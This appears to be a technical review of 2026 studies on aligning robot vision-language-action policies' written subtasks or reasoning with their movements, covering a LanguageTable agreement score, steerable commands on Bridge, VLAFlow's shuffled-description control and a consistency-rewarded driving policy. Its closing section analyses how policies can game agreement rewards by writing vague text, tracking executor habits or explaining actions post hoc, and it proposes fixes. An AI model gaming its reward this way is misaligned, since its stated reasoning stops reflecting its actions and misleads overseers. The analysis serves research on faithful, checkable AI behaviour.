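*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for how well a robot's actions match language, and uses it in training. The dataset is LanguageTable, in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. Each recording has an overall goal, such as putting all the blocks in a vertical line, and people described its segments in phrases like "move the green circle near to the green star".

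The planner and executor are separate networks. The planner is a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters. The executor is SmolVLA, a small VLA that takes the image, the overall goal and the subtask, and outputs eight steps of movement.

A third network does the scoring. It turns an image and a trajectory into one vector, $m$, and a phrase into another, $w$. Training pulls each trajectory towards its own phrase and away from the others in the batch:

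$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(m_i,w_i)/\rho\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(m_i,w_k)/\rho\big)}$$

where $\rho$ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the loss separates phrases. A matching term does the same for each phrase against all the trajectories. The cosine between $m$ and $w$ then serves as the agreement score, and preference training works as follows:

1. For one image and goal, sample several pairs of subtask and trajectory.
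2. Score every pair.
3. Keep the pair with the highest score and the pair with the lowest.
4. Update the planner so that it becomes more likely to write the subtask from the high-scoring pair and less likely to write the other.

Only the planner's weights change. If the planner writes "move the green circle" and the executor pushes the red star, the low score makes the planner less likely to write that phrase in that scene, but it doesn't correct the executor.

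| Source of the subtask | Word overlap with human phrases (ROUGE) | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Human phrases | – | 0.158 |
| Planner trained on human phrases | 0.405 | 0.164 |
| The same planner after preference training | 0.300 | 0.163 |
| The same, with a score from SigLIP 2 | 0.307 | 0.163 |
| The same, with a score from CLIP | 0.298 | 0.164 |

Wulff and colleagues conclude that preference training performs about as well as supervised training and needs fewer labels. The trajectory errors are almost equal, but the paper gives no agreement score for any version, so it is unclear whether the words and movements matched better afterwards.

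Trajectory error is also a weak substitute for an agreement score here. Replacing the planner's text with the correct human phrase lowered the error only from 0.164 to 0.158, while the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.04. The cosine similarity between predicted and recorded trajectories was close to zero in every version, which suggests that the executor had learned little about which way to push, so the planner had very little to align with.

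The last two rows of the table are another reason for doubt. Training on scores from SigLIP 2 and CLIP gave nearly the same results, even though these models compare pictures with text and never receive the trajectory. Any gains in this experiment therefore did not depend on looking at the motion.

The method also saves less labeling than it appears to, because the planner had already trained on human phrases for 1,500 steps before its 100 steps of preference training, and the scoring network learned from the same phrases. It might still help a team that has labels for some recordings and wants to use the unlabeled ones.

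### Commands that specify more of the movement

Another approach keeps the ordinary action loss but changes the text paired with each movement. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* uses this approach to address failures like the repeated "grasp the screw" mentioned earlier. In that run, the robot picked up a toy corn cob twice and a mushroom twice, and the planner could only repeat the command because it had no commands other than subtasks.

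The researchers trained an executor on six kinds of command:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Whole task | "put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" |
| Motion | "move left" |
| Gripper trace | Move along a list of pixel positions |
| Point | Grasp the object at a pixel position |
| Combination | Move left to the carrot at a pixel position |

They generated the commands automatically for Bridge, a public dataset of table-top manipulation. Vision models located the objects and the gripper in every frame, and Gemini divided the recordings into subtasks and rewrote each subtask in the different styles. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and almost two million commands. During training, they paired each frame with one of its commands, chosen at random.

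Training with detailed commands should work because they add information that the picture lacks. A gripper trace describes the path the arm is about to take, so a network that ignores it has a higher training loss on almost every frame. Rewording "pick up the carrot" varies the language but adds no information about the movement.

In the first test, a person watched the robot and issued commands at least two seconds apart. When the person could use all six kinds of command, the robot succeeded nearly every time. Points and traces worked best for objects whose names were missing from the training data. When the person could use only one kind, motions worked best overall, and every other kind worked better than whole-task labels.

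The researchers then trained a planner to choose the commands:

| System | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenVLA | 50.5 |
| Ordinary π0.5, fine-tuned on Bridge | 61.3 |
| Steerable OpenVLA, planner without written reasoning | 66.7 |
| Steerable OpenVLA, planner with written reasoning | 84.6 |
| Steerable π0.5, planner with written reasoning | 83.7 |

Richer commands account for only part of these gains. The steerable systems also have a separate planner, and about 18 points of the 34-point difference between the first and fourth rows came from letting that planner reason in writing before choosing a command.

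A cleaner comparison used Gemini 3.0 as the planner and let it issue either subtasks alone or several kinds of command. Average progress on ten multi-step tasks was 64 percent with subtasks alone and 84 percent with several kinds of command. On "put the screw on the plate", progress rose from 30 to 80 percent. The paper does not report how often the robot carried out each command, but most of this improvement must have come from commands that the executor followed better, since the planner and its instructions were otherwise the same.

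Some commands are so vague that the robot's motion depends largely on the scene. When told to "move left", the robot usually moved left and down towards an object it could pick up. If it was already holding something, it moved towards a likely container. This was often what the person wanted. But with two objects on the left, the robot might go to either one, since both movements would match the command.

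The method needs recordings in which the robot does many different things. The researchers say it would not suit LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task are nearly identical, because commands can only produce behaviour that is already in the data. The executor also sometimes ignored a correct command and picked up an object it had just put down.

A single network that writes its own subtasks also takes longer to generate a list of pixel positions than "pick up the knife", and a person standing next to the robot will find the list much harder to read. The combined style seems the best compromise, since "pick up the knife" followed by one position keeps the readable phrase and gives the action step a target position.

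### Descriptions that match the movement

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether text helps training because the text matches the motion or because any extra text loss benefits the backbone. Their framework, VLAFlow, trains policies with the same architecture on the same 5,000 hours of robot data and varies only the losses. Each policy has a backbone with four billion parameters and an action expert that produces chunks of 16 commands by flow matching.

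In one version, the backbone also learns to describe each action chunk in text. A program writes each description from the recorded commands, as either a template sentence or a list of whole numbers. The text loss has a weight of 0.1. After this first stage, the policy trains on actions alone, and it generates no text when running on the robot.

For the control, Xia and colleagues shuffled the descriptions within each batch. The backbone saw the same vocabulary and sentence patterns, but the description attached to a frame usually belonged to some other movement. The instructions and the recorded actions stayed in their proper places. The table adds the results for a policy that trained on actions without any descriptions:

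| Test | No descriptions (%) | Matched (%) | Shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 68.8 | 72.3 | 65.8 |
| WidowX arm, simulated | 65.9 | 65.6 | 47.1 |
| RT-1 robot, simulated, standard visuals | 68.2 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| RT-1 robot, simulated, altered visuals | 55.5 | 59.2 | 33.3 |

Matched descriptions beat shuffled ones in every row, by as much as 26 points, so the content of the text matters. But the first column shows that shuffled descriptions hurt more than matched ones helped. On the WidowX arm, matched descriptions made no difference compared with none, so the whole 18.5-point gap came from the harm done by shuffling. On LIBERO-Plus, about half of the gap came from that harm and half from the benefit of matched descriptions. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that shuffled text gives the network contradictory training.

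The benefit of matched text was clearest with reworded instructions. In that part of LIBERO-Plus, success rose from 75.4 percent without descriptions to 84.6 percent with them. Freezing the backbone during the first stage did slightly better, at 86.6 percent, but it did much worse than descriptions on the WidowX arm. So the descriptions help partly by protecting the language ability the backbone already had.

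A developer could run the same test on subtask labels, but should shuffle only the text that the network learns to write. In VLAFlow the backbone only had to predict the shuffled text, whereas in a π0.5-style policy the action step also takes the subtask as input, and shuffling that input would teach the action step to ignore it. The experiment should also include a version with no subtask text, to show whether correct labels help or shuffled labels hurt.

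#### Blocking the action loss

Xia and colleagues had expected the action loss to interfere with the backbone, so they also tried a stop-gradient. With it, success on ordinary LIBERO hardly changed, going from 97.2 to 96.3 percent, but success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 72.3 to 45.8 percent.

The gap is very large. The insulated policy did worse even than the 59.9 percent reached by an action-only policy that had skipped the 5,000 hours of robot data. The result fits the driving and robot-arm experiments in which coupling helped most when the backbone had little other training in movement. Descriptions of actions seem to have been a poor replacement for the action loss, even though their whole-number format resembles action tokens. If the block also stayed in place during the second stage, which has no text loss, the backbone would have received no training in that stage, and this could explain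 part of the gap.

These experiments concern what the backbone learns. They provide less evidence about whether a policy's movements follow its predicted subtask, because this policy generates no text at run time.

### Rewarding consistency in a driving policy

Foutter and colleagues come closest to training on the objective at the start of this section. Their driving policy writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next action and a manoeuvre from a fixed list, then outputs 24 positions covering the next six seconds.

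The researchers first checked whether improving a model's driving also improves its reasoning. An annotator compared two versions of the Alpamayo driving model, one trained only on demonstrations and one also trained with reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The annotator judged whether the written reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version predicted the more accurate path.

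Improvements in reasoning and steering were only weakly linked. Reinforcement learning improved steering most reliably in scenes where the annotator also preferred the new reasoning. But the paths often improved when the reasoning had stayed the same, when neither explanation fitted the scene, and even when the older explanation was better. A developer who trains only on the quality of the motion can't assume that the text will improve too.

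#### The critic

The researchers therefore trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to judge whether the parts of an answer fit together. It is a VLM with four billion parameters that checks five links:

- The scene description fits the camera image.
- The justification follows from the scene.
- The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the manoeuvre.
- The path does what the justification describes.

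The critic's training set has 40,000 examples, split equally among four sources: annotated demonstrations, the policy's own answers, answers with one part swapped in from another scene, and answers in which Gemini rewrote one part to create a subtle contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every link. On 250 new examples, the critic's balanced accuracy was 0.88 for the link between manoeuvre and path, 0.90 for justification and path, and 0.78 for scene and justification.

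The policy then trained by reinforcement learning on this reward:

$$r=-\text{(average path error)}+\sum_{e=1}^{5}\log P_e(\text{consistent})+r_{\text{format}}$$

$P_e$ is the critic's probability that link $e$ is consistent, and $r_{\text{format}}$ penalises answers with missing parts. Because of the logarithms, one bad link outweighs several good ones. Five links at 0.9 give a total penalty of about 0.5. If one drops to 0.01, the total rises to 5.0, and that link alone is penalised as much as 4.6 metres of average path error.

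For each scene, the policy produces 16 answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The text and the path are in the same output sequence, so training can change both. A flow-matching expert does not directly give the probability of the action chunk it produced, so a π0.5-style policy would need the reward applied to action tokens or a reinforcement learning method designed for flow matching.

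#### Results

The main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Gemini judged the links.

| Training | Path error (m) | All links consistent (%) | Path fits manoeuvre (%) | Path fits justification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Reward from a general VLM judge | 4.28 | 57.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
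| Reward for accuracy and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the gains in faithfulness as 4 and 18 percent, but these are percentage points, from 57.5 and 43.4 to 61.4. The lead over the general judge, which compared each answer with a reference answer, shrank to 2.4 points on new American scenes. In the last two columns, which are the most relevant to plan adherence, the consistency reward added 9 and 12 points to the results of accuracy training. Path error rose by about 4 percent.

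Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results, so the policy may have partly learned to give answers that Gemini accepts. A human check of the trained policy's answers would have been useful. The critic's weaknesses also carried over to the policy. On the two links that involve the scene description, the policy trained with the critic did worse than the one trained with the general judge.

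A second test measured how the policies respond to rare hazards. The researchers took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard to each, such as a fire on the road or a fallen cyclist. A policy passed if its reasoning and its path both responded to the hazard consistently. The policy trained for consistency passed in 7.6 percent of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6 percent, which the abstract reports as a 1.6-fold improvement. The difference is five scenes versus three, so it could easily be chance. When judged on path alone, the policy trained for consistency responded in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the version trained only on path accuracy and 10 for Alpamayo.

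### Agreement without dependence

Training on an agreement score rewards the policy for anything that raises the score, and there are easier ways to raise it than making the motion follow the text.

The policy can write vague subtasks that match many different motions. "Deal with the dishes" agrees with reaching for the plate, the cup or the tap. Foutter and colleagues instructed Gemini to count a justification as consistent with any path if it makes no specific claim about the movement. Their fixed list of manoeuvres limits the problem, because the policy must choose one, such as "turn left" or "yield". The justifications have no such limit, and the paper does not measure whether they became less specific during training.

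A developer can remove the advantage of vague text by subtracting the score that the same text would get with other movements from the same scene:

$$R'(\hat\ell,a)=R(\hat\ell,a)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R(\hat\ell,a_j)$$

"Deal with the dishes" fits the actual movement and all the alternatives, so it scores $1-1=0$. "Pick up the plate" fits only the actual movement, so it scores $1-0=1$. The contrastive loss that Wulff and colleagues used has some of this effect, because a phrase that fits many trajectories can't be close to all of them, but they did not test it on vague phrases.

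Training can also teach the planner to predict the executor's habits. Suppose an executor pushes the red block 80 percent of the time and the green block 20 percent, whatever the text. If the planner names each block half the time, they agree in

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=50\%$$

of trials. If preference training makes the planner always write "push the red block", agreement rises to 80 percent. The executor has not changed, and changing the text still has no effect on it. The robot may even have become worse at its job, because the planner no longer asks for the green block when the task needs it. The method of Wulff and colleagues is exposed to this problem because it updates only the planner. The driving policy is exposed as well, though less so. Its accuracy reward holds the path close to what a human driver did, so it may be easier for training to adjust the words than the path.

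The hardest case is still a policy that chooses its action from the image and then describes that action correctly. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot rule this out. The hazard test cannot either, because it changes the image, so a policy that derives both its explanation and its path directly from the image would pass.

They did try a reward that targets dependence more directly. It compares how probable the policy's path is after its own reasoning with how probable the same path is after reasoning for a different manoeuvre:

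$$r_{\text{swap}}=\tanh\Big(10\,\big[p(a\mid o,\hat\ell)-\tfrac15\textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{5}p(a\mid o,\ell_k')\big]\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the average probability per position, and each $\ell_k'$ is reasoning borrowed from another answer. If the path has a probability of 0.6 after the policy's own reasoning and 0.5 after the borrowed reasoning, the reward is $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$. After this training, all the links were consistent in 43.9 percent of answers, almost the same as with the accuracy reward alone. But consistency is the wrong measure for this reward, and the paper does not include the useful comparison, a swap test before and after this training.

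Because this reward counts any dependence on the text, a policy could also exploit it by learning to speed up after writing "slow down". A developer would need to combine the reward with a check that the path does what the text describes.

The other two studies largely avoid these problems because neither trains on an agreement score. In VLAFlow, a fixed program writes the descriptions from the recorded commands, so training can't make them vague to raise a score. With the steerable policies, the commands come from a person or a separate planner. When a person picks an object and the robot goes to it, the command determined the robot's choice, unless the robot would have gone there anyway. Near-perfect success with human commands is therefore better evidence that the motion depends on the text than a high agreement score on text the policy wrote itself.

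The same idea could become a training objective. The developer lists $K$ subtasks that are possible in a scene and need different movements, gives each one to the action step in turn, and rewards the movement that carries it out:

$$J_{\text{swap}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,\ell_k)}\big[R(\ell_k,a)\big]$$

A policy that ignores its text moves the same way for every $\ell_k$. Each of its movements can match at most one subtask, so it can't score above $1/K$. With two blocks, the executor that prefers red scores $(0.8+0.2)/2=50$ percent, and rewording the planner's output can't raise this. None of the four studies trained a policy this way. Training this way would require a reliable judge and a scene that the developer can reset, so a simulator is the natural place to start.

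Teams that use only imitation learning can get some of the same effect through how they collect data. Operators can set up one scene and demonstrate every subtask possible in it equally often. With two subtasks, the text then provides one bit of information that the image lacks, so the network can lower its ordinary action loss by using the text.
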